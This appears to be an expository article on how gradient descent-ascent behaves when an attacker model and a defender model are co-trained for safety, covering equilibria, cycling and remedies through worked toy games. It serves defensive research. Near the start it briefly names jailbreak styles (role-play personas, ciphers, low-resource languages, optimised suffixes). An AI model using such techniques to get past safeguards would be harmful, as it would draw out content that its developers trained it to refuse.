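# Which equilibrium gradient descent-ascent reaches when attacker and defender models are trained together

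## The game, the equilibria and the update rules

Adversarial co-training aims to make a language model safer by training it alongside a second model that attacks it. The attacker writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, the defender answers them, and a judge, usually a third model, scores the result. Both sides then update their parameters, the attacker to succeed more often and the defender to fail less often. Several research groups published such systems in 2025 and 2026, and most use game theory to explain why the method should work. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2025) proves that a defender gives a safe answer to every prompt at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. Gradient updates may reach such an equilibrium, settle somewhere else or never settle,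 and the proof does not cover which of these happens.

Jailbreaks are prompts that get a safety-trained model to produce what it was trained to refuse. People wrote the early ones by hand, as role-play personas or as requests in Morse code or in languages with little training data. Automated search followed once developers released open-weight models, as Wen, He and colleagues recount in *MAGIC* (2026). Some methods use gradients to find suffixes that stop a model from refusing, and others have a language model rewrite a prompt until it works. Developers who run such searches against their own models call this automated red-teaming. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues trace the idea of a trained attacker to Ethan Perez and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning in 2022 to teach one language model to attack another. Much of the later work trained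 the attacker against a fixed defender, while standard safety training trains the defender against a fixed set of attacks. Defenders trained on fixed attacks remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt, which is the argument for training both models together.

### Harm as a function of two models

Write x for the defender's parameters and y for the attacker's. The quantity the two sides fight over is the expected harm:

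f(x, y) = the average of harm(p, r), over prompts p that attacker y writes and answers r that defender x gives to them.

The defender tries to lower f and the attacker tries to raise it. If neither has any other objective, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss and the game is zero-sum. Papers often replace harm with a safety reward, which only flips the signs. If the two objectives are not exact opposites, each side needs its own function and the game is general-sum. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) prefer a general-sum game in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, because a strictly opposed attacker is also rewarded for making the defender produce gibberish.

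Papers report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or harmful goals for which the defender gives the harmful result. This rate estimates f for one attacker. A benchmark of stored prompts fixes y in advance, so it gives no bound on f for an attacker that has studied this defender.

A best response is the strategy that does best against a given, fixed opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair (x₀, y₀) in which each strategy is a best response to the other:

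f(x₀, y) ≤ f(x₀, y₀) ≤ f(x, y₀) for every x and y.

The left-hand inequality is the safety guarantee, because it means no other attacker gets more harm out of this defender than y₀ does. Exploitability measures the distance from equilibrium as the amount a player could gain by switching to a best response. It is zero for both players exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

Nash's definition has no order of play. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player (the leader) commits first, foreseeing the best response of the other (the follower). The harm is the minimum over x of the maximum over y (min-max) if the defender leads, and the maximum over y of the minimum over x (max-min) if the attacker leads. Max-min never exceeds min-max, because the follower has the advantage of knowing the leader's choice.

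A small example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a developer can harden a model against only one of two attack styles. Each entry in the payoff matrix is the share of attempts that cause harm.

| | Attacker uses role-play | Attacker uses ciphers |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards against role-play | 10% | 70% |
| Defender guards against ciphers | 50% | 10% |

If the defender commits first, guarding against role-play leads to 70% harm and guarding against ciphers leads to 50%, so it guards against ciphers. If the attacker commits first, the defender picks the matching guard, and harm is 10% for either attack. No cell of the table is a Nash equilibrium, because in each one either the attacker or the defender would do better by switching.

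Both sides can also randomise. If the defender guards against role-play with probability 0.4 and against ciphers with probability 0.6, role-play succeeds 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 50 = 34% of the time, and ciphers succeed 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 10 = 34% of the time. If the attacker uses role-play with probability 0.6 and ciphers with probability 0.4, the attack succeeds 34% of the time against either guard. Neither side can then do better by changing its own probabilities, and it no longer matters who commits first, provided that the follower knows the leader's probabilities but not which option was drawn.

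### The minimax theorem and neural networks

The agreement at 34% is an instance of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 and Maurice Sion generalised in 1958. The theorem applies when f is convex in x (curving upward or straight along every line) and concave in y (curving downward or straight), and when both strategy sets are convex (containing every point between any two members) and compact (closed and bounded). Min-max then equals max-min, and a Nash equilibrium exists. The theorem applies to the table when both players randomise, because expected harm is linear in each player's probabilities.

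Network parameters do not meet these conditions, as Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues explain in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (2020). Weights are unbounded, which a cap would fix, but the more serious problem is that f is neither convex nor concave in the weights. Even so, f can be well-behaved in the models that the weights produce, since expected harm is linear in the attacker's distribution over prompts and in the defender's distribution over answers to each prompt. However, a single network of the same size may be unable to reproduce an equal mixture of two networks' behaviour, and averaging their weights gives behaviour that matches neither network nor the mixture. Gidel and colleagues prove that single networks of limited capacity can still form an approximate equilibrium in games whose payoff is linear in each player's model, by showing that a somewhat larger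 network can imitate a small mixture. It is therefore reasonable to look for an equilibrium between two networks, though the theorem does not show that gradient training will find it.

Without such structure, the game may have no equilibrium. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2020) gives the example f(x, y) = sin(x + y). Wherever both slopes are zero, f is either at a peak, where the defender can lower it by moving, or at a trough, where the attacker can raise it by moving. Min-max and max-min are equal again if each player may draw a whole network at random from a distribution over networks with bounded weights, but developers normally release a single network.

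### Order of moves and order of commitment

Within a single exchange, the attacker moves first, since the defender sees the prompt before it answers. The order is reversed for the models' parameters. A developer fixes the defender's weights and releases the model, and attackers then adapt to it for as long as it stays in use. Jin and colleagues interpret adversarial training in this order, with one player picking a classifier and the other then picking the noise that will fool it. The harm that matters after release is therefore the min-max value, with the defender as leader. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems*, likewise hold that most machine-learning applications require treating the minimax problem as sequential, and note that the sequential and simultaneous versions agree in the convex-concave case.

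The formulas in the co-training papers tend to follow the order of the exchange, with the attacker first. Liu and colleagues put the attacker's optimisation on the outside and the defender's on the inside, and Wen and colleagues have the attacker optimise against the defender's best response. If this order is read as the order of commitment, the attacker is the leader in both formulas. In the table above, that reading gives 10% harm for a model that would face 50% after release.

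Wen and colleagues aim for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender's answer is optimal for every possible prompt, even those the attacker never sends. A Nash equilibrium requires this only for the prompts the attacker does send. In a zero-sum game, the defender's answers to unsent prompts may then be worse than the best available, but they cannot be more harmful than the equilibrium value, because otherwise the attacker would start sending those prompts.

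If a defender gave the best answer to every prompt, the order of commitment would not matter, because a single x would minimise f against every attacker. Paulus and colleagues rely on a version of this point, that the optimal policy does not depend on the attacker when the defender can set its answer to each prompt separately, as in a lookup table. A network shares its weights across prompts, so hardening it against one kind of prompt can make it perform worse on another. The single guard in the 2-by-2 game represents this limitation. How far min-max and max-min differ for a real model depends on how much shared weights constrain the defender, which none of these papers measures.

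### Local equilibria

Gradients depend only on the function near the current parameters, so results about gradient training concern local equilibria. A point (x₀, y₀) is a local Nash equilibrium if it satisfies the Nash inequalities for all x near x₀ and y near y₀. A local minimax point is the local form of the Stackelberg equilibrium with the defender as leader. At such a point, y₀ is a local maximum of f(x₀, ·), and x₀ is a local minimum of the worst harm an attacker can cause by changing y slightly from y₀.

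For a smooth f without constraints, both kinds are stationary points, where the two players' gradients are zero. Second derivatives tell them apart. Let A be the matrix of second derivatives of f in x, C the matrix in y, and B the matrix of mixed derivatives, which records how the defender's gradient shifts when the attacker moves. Jin and colleagues give these sufficient conditions at a stationary point:

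- Strict local Nash equilibrium: A is positive definite (f curves upwards in every direction of x) and C is negative definite (f curves downwards in every direction of y).
- Strict local minimax point: C is negative definite and A − B C⁻¹ Bᵀ is positive definite.

The expression in the second condition is the Schur complement. If the defender changes x by a small amount dx, the attacker's best response changes by −C⁻¹ Bᵀ dx. Substituting that response into f leaves a function of x alone, and the Schur complement is its curvature. A is the curvature of f in x when the attacker is held fixed.

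Jin and colleagues illustrate the difference with f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y² at the point (0, 0). With y held at 0, the harm is −x², and the defender can lower it by moving x in either direction, so the point is not a local Nash equilibrium. But the attacker's best response to x is y = 5x/2, and along that line the harm is 5.25x², which is lowest at zero. The Schur complement is −2 + 25/2 = 10.5, and the point is a strict local minimax point. Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point, but this example shows that the converse is false. If the attacker leads instead, A must be positive definite and C − Bᵀ A⁻¹ B must be negative definite.

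A global Stackelberg equilibrium need not be stationary. Another example from Jin and colleagues is f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos y, with x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π. The worst-case harm is lowest at x = 0, where the attacks y = π and y = −π are both optimal. Yet the slope in x at (0, π) is 0.2π, about 0.63, so a defender that follows its gradient moves away from x = 0, which weakens the attack at y = π but strengthens the one at y = −π.

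The total derivative of the leader's loss with respect to x combines the direct effect of x and its indirect effect through the follower's response. In a zero-sum game, the indirect effect is zero at the follower's best response, because the leader's loss is the negative of the follower's and so also has zero gradient in the follower's parameters there. In a general-sum game, the indirect effect is usually not zero, so a point where each player's gradient in its own parameters is zero may not satisfy even the first-order condition for a Stackelberg equilibrium.

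### Gradient descent-ascent

The simplest training rule is gradient descent-ascent (GDA). The defender steps down the gradient of f and the attacker steps up it. With η for the defender's step size and x′, y′ for the new parameters, the simultaneous form is

x′ = x − η ∂f/∂x (x, y)

y′ = y + τη ∂f/∂y (x, y)

and the alternating form changes only the second line, where the attacker responds to the defender's new parameters:

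y′ = y + τη ∂f/∂y (x′, y).

The timescale ratio τ is the attacker's learning rate divided by the defender's, following Fiez and Ratliff (2020), *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*. For small steps, a ratio of 5 acts much like five attacker steps for each defender step. As τ grows without limit, the attacker comes close to a local best response before the defender moves. This approximates the situation after release, when the defender is committed first and the attacker responds.

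Both forms have the same stationary points at every ratio τ, but the schedule and the ratio affect which of those points attract training. Some of the points that attract training are neither local Nash nor local Stackelberg equilibria, and these are called spurious.

Convergence also depends on whether the players update simultaneously or in turn. Lee, Cho and Yun note in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* (2024) that on f = xy, simultaneous GDA spirals outwards, while alternating GDA stays bounded without converging. They also prove that alternating GDA needs fewer steps in games with strong curvature on both sides, where both rules can converge. The number of steps grows with the square of the coupling between the players for simultaneous GDA, while the bound for alternating GDA grows only in proportion to that coupling. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had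 earlier shown a local version of this advantage in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021). They observed that practitioners mostly alternate, although theorists mostly analyse the simultaneous form.

### How language-model training differs

No co-training system for language models runs GDA in this form. Text consists of discrete tokens, so a trainer cannot differentiate the judge's score through it. Trainers instead use policy-gradient methods, which sample answers, score them, and raise the probability of those that scored well. For a fixed opponent, the basic version gives the gradient of f on average, with noise that depends on the number of samples.

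Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Wen and colleagues and Bullwinkel and colleagues use, changes the gradient. For each input, it draws a group of outputs, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1 become about −0.58 three times and 1.73 once, and so do rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.1. The division removes the size of the difference, so the speed at which each side learns depends on the spread of its rewards as well as on its learning rate. The effective τ can therefore drift during a run even when the settings are fixed.

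The groups also differ between the players. In Wen and colleagues' algorithm, the defender's group holds several answers to one prompt, and the attacker's holds several prompts written from one seed request. The players therefore reweight their gradients differently, so the two updates need not be opposite gradients of a single f, even when the raw rewards are exact opposites.

When every output in a group earns the same reward, GRPO has no learning signal, and Bullwinkel and colleagues set the update to zero. An attacker whose sampled prompts all fail therefore stops learning even if a successful prompt exists, and from outside this looks the same as an equilibrium.

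Clipping, which GRPO shares with the older proximal policy optimisation (PPO), mainly restrains the speed of training by limiting how far a model moves on one batch of samples. With a limit of 0.2, an answer with above-average reward stops contributing to the update once it is 1.2 times as likely as when it was sampled. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the limit takes effect only from the second pass over a batch.

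A KL penalty changes the game itself. It penalises each model for moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the one training started from. Paulus and colleagues show that, for lookup-table policies, the penalised game has a unique Nash equilibrium. For a given prompt, the defender's optimal probability for an answer is proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the reference model answers harmfully 20% of the time and a safe answer earns 1 more than a harmful one. With β = 0.5, the optimal defender still answers harmfully about 3% of the time. A smaller β reduces that share but never brings it to zero, so a theorem that guarantees complete safety at the equilibrium of the unpenalised game does not apply to the penalised one without modification.

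Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the basis of Paulus and colleagues' method, uses a judge's comparisons between pairs of outputs instead of numerical rewards. Training raises the probability of the winning output relative to the losing one, measured against the reference model. If the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the outputs' hidden scores, the ideal solution is the same as for the KL-penalised reward problem, but training takes a different path towards it. One variant also generates its training data from slow-moving averages of the two models, so each model trains against an average of its opponent's recent versions.

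Language-model training also departs from plain gradient descent-ascent in its optimiser, which is almost always Adam or a close relative. These optimisers divide each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradients and carry momentum over from earlier steps. The division largely cancels any common scaling of one side's gradients, so the real τ again differs from the nominal one. Momentum matters when the game's dynamics rotate, because the old gradients were computed against the opponent's earlier parameters.

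The definitions and the inequalities between min-max and max-min still hold here, since they involve no algorithm. Claims about where training goes are harder to transfer. For co-trained language models, it is a hypothesis that runs circle in games without a pure equilibrium, that alternating updates keep the circling bounded, or that a fast enough attacker steers the pair towards local minimax points. Fiez and Ratliff extend the last result to noisy gradients, but they assume the noise is centred on the true gradient of f, and their guarantee is local. It does not cover group normalisation, clipping or Adam, nor a system like that of Liu and colleagues, in which attacker and defender share one set of weights and x and y are not separate variables. The training recipe can evidently change the outcome, since Bullwinkel and colleagues obtained stable GRPO runs in a setting where Paulus and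 colleagues had reported GRPO to be unstable.

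## A two-style attack game in which training goes in circles

The smallest game in which gradient training goes in circles needs only two attack styles and one number for each player. As before, the attacker chooses between role-play and ciphers while the defender divides its protection between them. To keep the arithmetic simple, let an attack cause harm 10% of the time against the matching guard and 60% of the time against the wrong one. The attacker uses role-play with probability ½ + y, the defender guards against ciphers with probability ½ + x, and both x and y lie between −½ and ½. The attack meets the wrong guard with probability (½ + x)(½ + y) + (½ − x)(½ − y) = ½ + 2xy, so the expected harm is

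f(x, y) = 0.35 + xy.

The earlier table with uneven payoffs reduces to the same form, with a payoff of 0.34 + xy when x and y measure deviations from its 60:40 equilibrium.

When x is positive, the defender has too little protection against role-play, so the attacker gains by raising y. When y is positive, the attacker uses too much role-play, so the defender gains by lowering x. The point (0, 0) is the only Nash equilibrium because it is the only point where neither side can gain by changing its own strategy. An attacker who knows x can cause harm of 0.35 + |x|/2. This is 35% if the defender splits its protection evenly and 60% if it guards against only one style. The function has no curvature in x alone or in y alone (A and C are both zero), so the equilibrium does not meet the conditions for a strict local Nash equilibrium or a strict local minimax point.

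### Spirals and orbits

The slope of f in x is y, and the slope in y is x. With equal learning speeds, simultaneous GDA therefore gives

x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx.

Squaring both and adding them cancels the cross terms:

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

Each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²), wherever training starts. With η = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of 1.64 in 100 steps and 145 in 1,000. A full lap takes about 63 steps and adds 37% to the distance. For smaller η, each lap adds a fraction of roughly πη, so smaller steps reduce the growth but never eliminate it. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) derived the same factor in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* for a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces data and a second tries to distinguish it from real data. Their example has one parameter per network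 and behaves like xy near its equilibrium. Much of the theory of this game comes from efforts to stabilise GANs.

Probabilities are bounded, so training eventually reaches the limits at ±½. These limits contain the motion but don't stop it, as Shugart and Altschuler (2025) point out in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*. If training cuts off any step that would cross a limit, the pair with η = 0.1 settles into a loop in which measured harm swings between about 21% and 49%. A developer who saved the defender at 21% would have a model that suffers about 54% harm once an attacker switches to the other style. Harm also passes through 35%, the equilibrium value, when the defender guards against a single style and its worst case is 60%. The attack success rate against the current training partner is therefore a poor measure of the distance from equilibrium. That rate rose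 and fell in GPT-Red, a large run with one attacker and many defenders. An orbit would produce this pattern, but so could sampling noise or a change of training data.

Alternating updates replace the spiral with a closed curve. The defender moves to x′ = x − ηy, and the attacker then moves to y′ = y + ηx′. The quantity x² + y² − ηxy keeps its value throughout:

x′² + y′² − ηx′y′ = x′² + y′(y′ − ηx′) = x′² + y′y = x′² + y² + ηx′y = x′(x′ + ηy) + y² = x′x + y² = x² + y² − ηxy.

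For η below 2, this describes an ellipse around the equilibrium. With η = 0.1, the ellipse is nearly a circle, and the pair's distance from (0, 0) varies by about 5% over a lap. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) prove the general version for a harm function xᵀAy with any number of options on each side in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*. Their maximiser moves first, which reverses the sign of the cross term. Alternating updates also preserve area, or volume in higher dimensions. Henri Poincaré proved that when motion is bounded and preserves volume, almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

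The circling also occurs when probabilities are not treated as free parameters. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) shows this for a large family of learning rules in continuous time. Under these rules, each player chooses the mix that maximizes accumulated payoff minus a penalty on extreme mixes. The family includes multiplicative weights, which turns accumulated payoffs into probabilities through an exponential formula like the softmax at the output of a language model. In any two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which both players use every option, almost every run repeatedly returns close to its starting point. This remains true if the players use different penalties or if one side's payoffs are rescaled.

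According to the same paper, the rules can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure, meaning that neither side randomises. Suppose the developer finds a third guard that holds role-play to 5% and ciphers to 6%. That guard beats both of the others whatever the attacker does, so the defender moves to it, the attacker settles on ciphers, and the circling stops. Whether to expect co-trained language models to circle therefore depends on whether protecting against one kind of attack weakens protection against another.

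### A faster attacker

Letting the attacker learn faster does not make training converge. With timescale ratio τ, the attacker's update becomes y′ = y + τηx. Under simultaneous updates, τx² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + τη² at each step. With η = 0.1 and τ = 10, the rescaled distance √(τx² + y²) grows by a factor of 117 in 100 steps, compared with 1.64 when τ = 1. Alternating updates conserve τx² + y² − τηxy, so they still orbit as long as τη² is below 4.

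Extra attacker steps are exactly equivalent to a larger τ here, because the attacker's gradient does not change while x is fixed. With η = 0.1, the orbit stays closed for up to 400 attacker steps per defender step and opens outwards beyond that. Mescheder and colleagues give the corresponding formula for their GAN, and their experiments with two learning rates did not converge either. Fiez and Ratliff's guarantee for fast attackers does not apply, because it requires f to curve downwards in y.

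Shugart and Altschuler prove a more general result for xy without limits on the variables: GDA fails with any schedule of non-negative step sizes, even if the two players' step sizes vary separately. A simultaneous step with sizes α and β multiplies areas by 1 + αβ, which is never less than 1, so a patch of starting points cannot shrink to the equilibrium. Their remedy is to take some steps backwards. If the defender takes a step of size η forwards while the attacker takes one backwards, and both then reverse direction, the two steps together multiply x and y by 1 − η². Deliberately making a defender less safe on alternate steps would be a strange way to train a language model, but the example shows that the difficulty comes from the pattern of updates, since the gradients are exact.

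A faster attacker reduces the damage. *Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) compared several modifications on a simple GAN and found that extra training for one side narrowed the cycles most but did not remove them. The two-style game shows why, since the defender's swings shrink to about 1/(2√τ) once the attacker's reach their limits at ±½. With τ = 25 and small alternating steps, x stays within about 0.1 of the even split, and worst-case harm peaks at 40% instead of 60%.

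If the attacker instead finds its exact best response before every defender step, the defender faces a harm of 0.35 + |x|/2, which is convex in x. The defender then moves to within η/2 of the even split and hops back and forth across it. Gradually shrinking η removes the hopping. Daskalakis and colleagues also note this possibility, but consider it too computationally demanding to solve one side's problem completely after every step of the other.

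### Averaging over time

Although the players keep moving, the average of their strategies settles. Under alternating updates the attacker's changes add up to

y_T − y₀ = η(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T),

so the defender's average x over T steps equals (y_T − y₀)/(ηT). On a bounded orbit the numerator stays bounded and the average shrinks in proportion to 1/T. For an orbit of radius 0.1 and η = 0.1, the average after 1,000 steps lies within about 0.002 of zero. A defender that plays this average has worst-case harm of 35.1%, while the defender at the end of the run may have 40%.

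This sum is harder to simplify when the probabilities reach their limits. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average under alternating updates still approaches equilibrium at the rate 1/T if the equilibrium uses every option and the step size is small. The paper's computer-assisted worst-case calculations suggest that the rate for simultaneous updates is only 1/√T. Cutting the error to a tenth would then take 100 times as many steps, compared with 10 times as many under alternating updates.

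All of these results apply to averaged strategies. In the two-style game, x is a probability, so averaging parameters is the same as averaging strategies, but this is not true in a network. For example, suppose a network with two weights, u and v, guards against ciphers with probability 1/(1 + e^(−uv)). The weights (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both give 98%. Averaging the weights gives (0, 0) and a probability of 50%, whereas averaging the two strategies still gives 98%.

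A developer could play the average strategy faithfully by keeping many saved versions of the defender and drawing one at random for each conversation. Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Perturbation in Solving Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization*, object that averaging requires storing a model for every step of training. Training one new network to imitate the mixture takes less storage but loses some accuracy. Paulus and colleagues use moving averages of weights in AdvGame, but these approximate an average strategy only to the extent that behaviour changes almost linearly between the combined versions, and none of the theorems about averages covers this procedure.

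### Steps that look ahead

Other remedies aim to make the last iterate converge, so that the developer can release the final model. Plain GDA spirals outwards because each player follows a gradient that is already out of date when the opponent moves. The extragradient method makes a trial step, computes both gradients at the trial point, and applies them from the original point. On xy this gives

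x′ = (1 − η²)x − ηy and y′ = (1 − η²)y + ηx,

and each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for any η between 0 and 1. The cost is a second gradient computation per step.

The optimistic method avoids most of this cost by using the previous gradient to predict the next one:

x′ = x − 2ηy + ηy₋ and y′ = y + 2ηx − ηx₋,

where x₋ and y₋ are the values one step earlier. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that the last iterate comes close to equilibrium in games of the form xᵀAy, at a distance that depends on the step size. *Interaction Matters* (2018) sharpens this to exponential convergence when A is square and invertible. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) extends convergence to a class of games that includes some outside the convex-concave case, and *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026)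 obtains exponential rates in harmonic games, a class characterised by conflicting interests.

In the bilinear game, positive momentum, which Adam uses by default, turns even the orbit from alternating updates into an outward spiral. *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues, 2018) compared positive, zero and negative momentum in this game under simultaneous and alternating updates. Only alternating updates with negative momentum converged.

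Optimism also depends on the opponent's next gradient resembling its last. In experiments on generating DNA sequences and small images, Daskalakis and colleagues got better results from optimistic training when they updated the two networks equally often than when they updated one five times for each update of the other. So training one side for many steps at a time, which helps approximate a best response, makes optimism a less effective remedy.

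Abe and colleagues report that optimistic methods can also lose last-iterate convergence when players must rely on noisy gradient estimates, as in language-model training. Newer algorithms converge despite noisy payoffs, but more slowly. In *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026), each player stays close to its running average and learns from the resulting payoffs. Halving the error takes about 16 times as many rounds. In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026), players also observe what the opponent did, and halving the error takes only about four times as many rounds. Co-training resembles this second setting because the trainer records both prompts and answers. However, both algorithms work on explicit strategies in games with linear payoffs,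 and playing near a running average raises the same difficulty for networks as averaging does.

### Penalties, and where they move the equilibrium

A penalty on extreme strategies supplies the curvature that xy lacks. Let the defender pay (λ/2)x² and the attacker pay (λ/2)y², so that the game becomes

f(x, y) = 0.35 + xy + (λ/2)(x² − y²).

A simultaneous step now multiplies the squared distance by (1 − ηλ)² + η². This factor is below 1 exactly when η < 2λ/(1 + λ²). With λ = 0.1, the step size must stay below about 0.198, so training converges at η = 0.1. With λ = 0.05, the limit is just under 0.1, so training at the same step size drifts slowly outwards.

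| Update rule, with η = 0.1 | Distance after 100 steps (start = 1) | Distance after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, ignoring the limits | 1.64 | 145 |
| Alternating | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| Optimistic | 0.61 | 0.006 |
| Simultaneous with penalty λ = 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.007 |

The extragradient and penalty rows agree because the two updates are identical on xy when λ = η and the penalty is centred on the equilibrium, as it is in the calculation above. An extragradient step pulls towards the equilibrium wherever it lies, while a penalty pulls towards a centre that the developer has chosen. For a KL penalty, that centre is the reference model, which may not play the equilibrium strategy.

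Suppose the defender's penalty is centred at a and the attacker's at b. Setting both gradients to zero gives the new equilibrium:

x = λ(λa − b)/(1 + λ²) and y = λ(a + λb)/(1 + λ²).

For small λ this is approximately x = −λb and y = λa, so the defender's displacement depends mainly on the attacker's reference model. If that reference uses role-play 90% of the time (b = 0.4) and the defender's reference is even (a = 0), a penalty of λ = 0.5 puts x at −0.16. The penalty keeps the attacker's mix tilted towards role-play, and the defender overprotects against role-play in response. After release, attackers without this penalty can switch to ciphers and cause 43% harm instead of 35%, even if training converged fully. With λ = 0.1 the figure is 37%, but convergence is slower and requires smaller steps.

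Abe and colleagues avoid the displacement by penalising only one player. An unpenalised attacker gains by moving whenever x differs from zero, so x must be exactly 0 at the new equilibrium. Only the attacker's strategy shifts, to y = λa. They prove that this works for any bilinear game when the penalty is small enough, and that alternating updates then converge exponentially fast. In a biased version of rock-paper-scissors with penalty strength 1.5, plain GDA circled, penalising both players led to a point far from the equilibrium, and penalising one player led to that player's exact equilibrium strategy. GAN researchers use a similar penalty. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) shows that penalising the discriminator's gradient makes training locally convergent in a one-parameter example that otherwise "runs in circles".

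The exactness depends on the form of the penalty. Abe and colleagues use squared distance, whose slope is bounded over the set of strategies. The slope of a KL penalty grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, so a defender whose best strategy is to give no harmful answers still gives some, as in the earlier 3% example.

Developers can also keep both penalties and move their centres. In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) solve the penalised game, make its solution the new centre, and repeat. In the two-style game, each round multiplies the distance from the original equilibrium by λ/√(1 + λ²), or 0.45 for λ = 0.5. A stronger penalty makes each round converge more easily but requires more rounds. Perolat and colleagues prove convergence for zero-sum and related games in which every equilibrium uses every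 option. They also trained neural networks on Leduc poker, a game small enough to compute each player's gain from a best response. Gradually weakening the penalty reduced the two players' combined gain to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for an earlier method, but training could diverge when the penalty became too weak. Periodically moving the centres let them keep the penalty strong.

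## Two quadratic games in which the learning speeds decide the outcome

In the two-style game, a faster attacker narrowed the defender's swings but never stopped the circling, because f had no curvature in x alone or in y alone. When f has such curvature, the timescale ratio τ can determine whether training converges, and some ratios make it converge to a point the developer should not want. Two games in which each player controls one number show both effects. In each game, f is the change in harm from its level at the origin, which is the only stationary point.

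### A good defender that only a fast attacker can hold in place

The first game is

f(x, y) = −x² + 2xy − y²/2.

As before, positive x means weak protection against role-play and positive y means heavy use of role-play, so harm rises when the two have the same sign. The new −x² term means that, against an attacker that stays at y = 0, a defender that is lopsided in either direction allows less harm than a balanced one. The origin is therefore not a Nash equilibrium.

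An attacker that knows x will play its best response, y = 2x, which makes the harm −x² + 4x² − 2x² = x². This worst-case harm is lowest at x = 0, so the origin is the Stackelberg equilibrium with the defender as leader. The second derivatives confirm this, since A = −2, B = 2 and C = −1 give a positive Schur complement, A − B²/C = 2.

Harm against the current attacker is again a poor measure of progress. A defender that moves from x = 0 to x = 0.5 lowers the harm by 0.25 if the attacker is frozen at y = 0. Once the attacker adapts, the harm rises to 0.25 above its level at the origin.

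For small steps, GDA follows the equations

dx/dt = 2x − 2y and dy/dt = τ(2x − y).

The Jacobian, the matrix of coefficients on the right-hand sides, has rows (2, −2) and (2τ, −τ). Its trace is 2 − τ and its determinant is −2τ + 4τ = 2τ. A linear system with two variables converges to the origin from every starting point exactly when the trace is negative and the determinant is positive. The determinant is always positive, so GDA converges to the origin only if τ exceeds 2.

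Suppose the defender has drifted from 0 to a small positive x. While the attacker is still near y = 0, the slope of f in x is about −2x, so gradient descent moves the defender further from 0. Once the attacker has reached y = 2x, the slope is +2x, and descent moves the defender back toward 0. The defender returns to 0 only if the attacker adjusts quickly enough.

At equal speeds, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian are (1 ± i√7)/2. Their real part is positive, so the pair moves away from the origin, and their imaginary part makes the path a spiral. Above τ = 6 + 4√2, or about 11.66, the eigenvalues are real and the path no longer spirals. Convergence is fastest near this ratio, where the distance to the origin shrinks at a rate of about 4.8 per unit of time. At higher ratios the rate falls towards 2, the value of the Schur complement, and an attacker already at its best response cannot help the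 defender by learning faster.

Finite steps change the threshold: with η = 0.1, simultaneous updates converge only if τ is above 2.5, while alternating updates converge if τ is above 1.67. Alternating updates also converge if the attacker takes two steps of the same size for each defender step. The spiral contracts when the determinant of the combined update is below 1, and this determinant is 1.2 × 0.9² = 0.97 with two attacker steps and 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 with one.

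### A stable point where the attacker is at its weakest

The second game changes two signs:

f(x, y) = x² + 2xy + y²/2.

When the attacker is at y = 0, the defender does best at x = 0. But when the defender is at x = 0, the harm is y²/2, which is smallest at y = 0, so the attacker would do more harm by moving in either direction. The origin is therefore neither a Nash equilibrium nor a Stackelberg equilibrium with the defender as leader.

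GDA now follows dx/dt = −2x − 2y and dy/dt = τ(2x + y). The Jacobian has rows (−2, −2) and (2τ, τ), so its trace is τ − 2 and its determinant is again 2τ. GDA therefore converges to the origin whenever τ is below 2, including at equal speeds (τ = 1).

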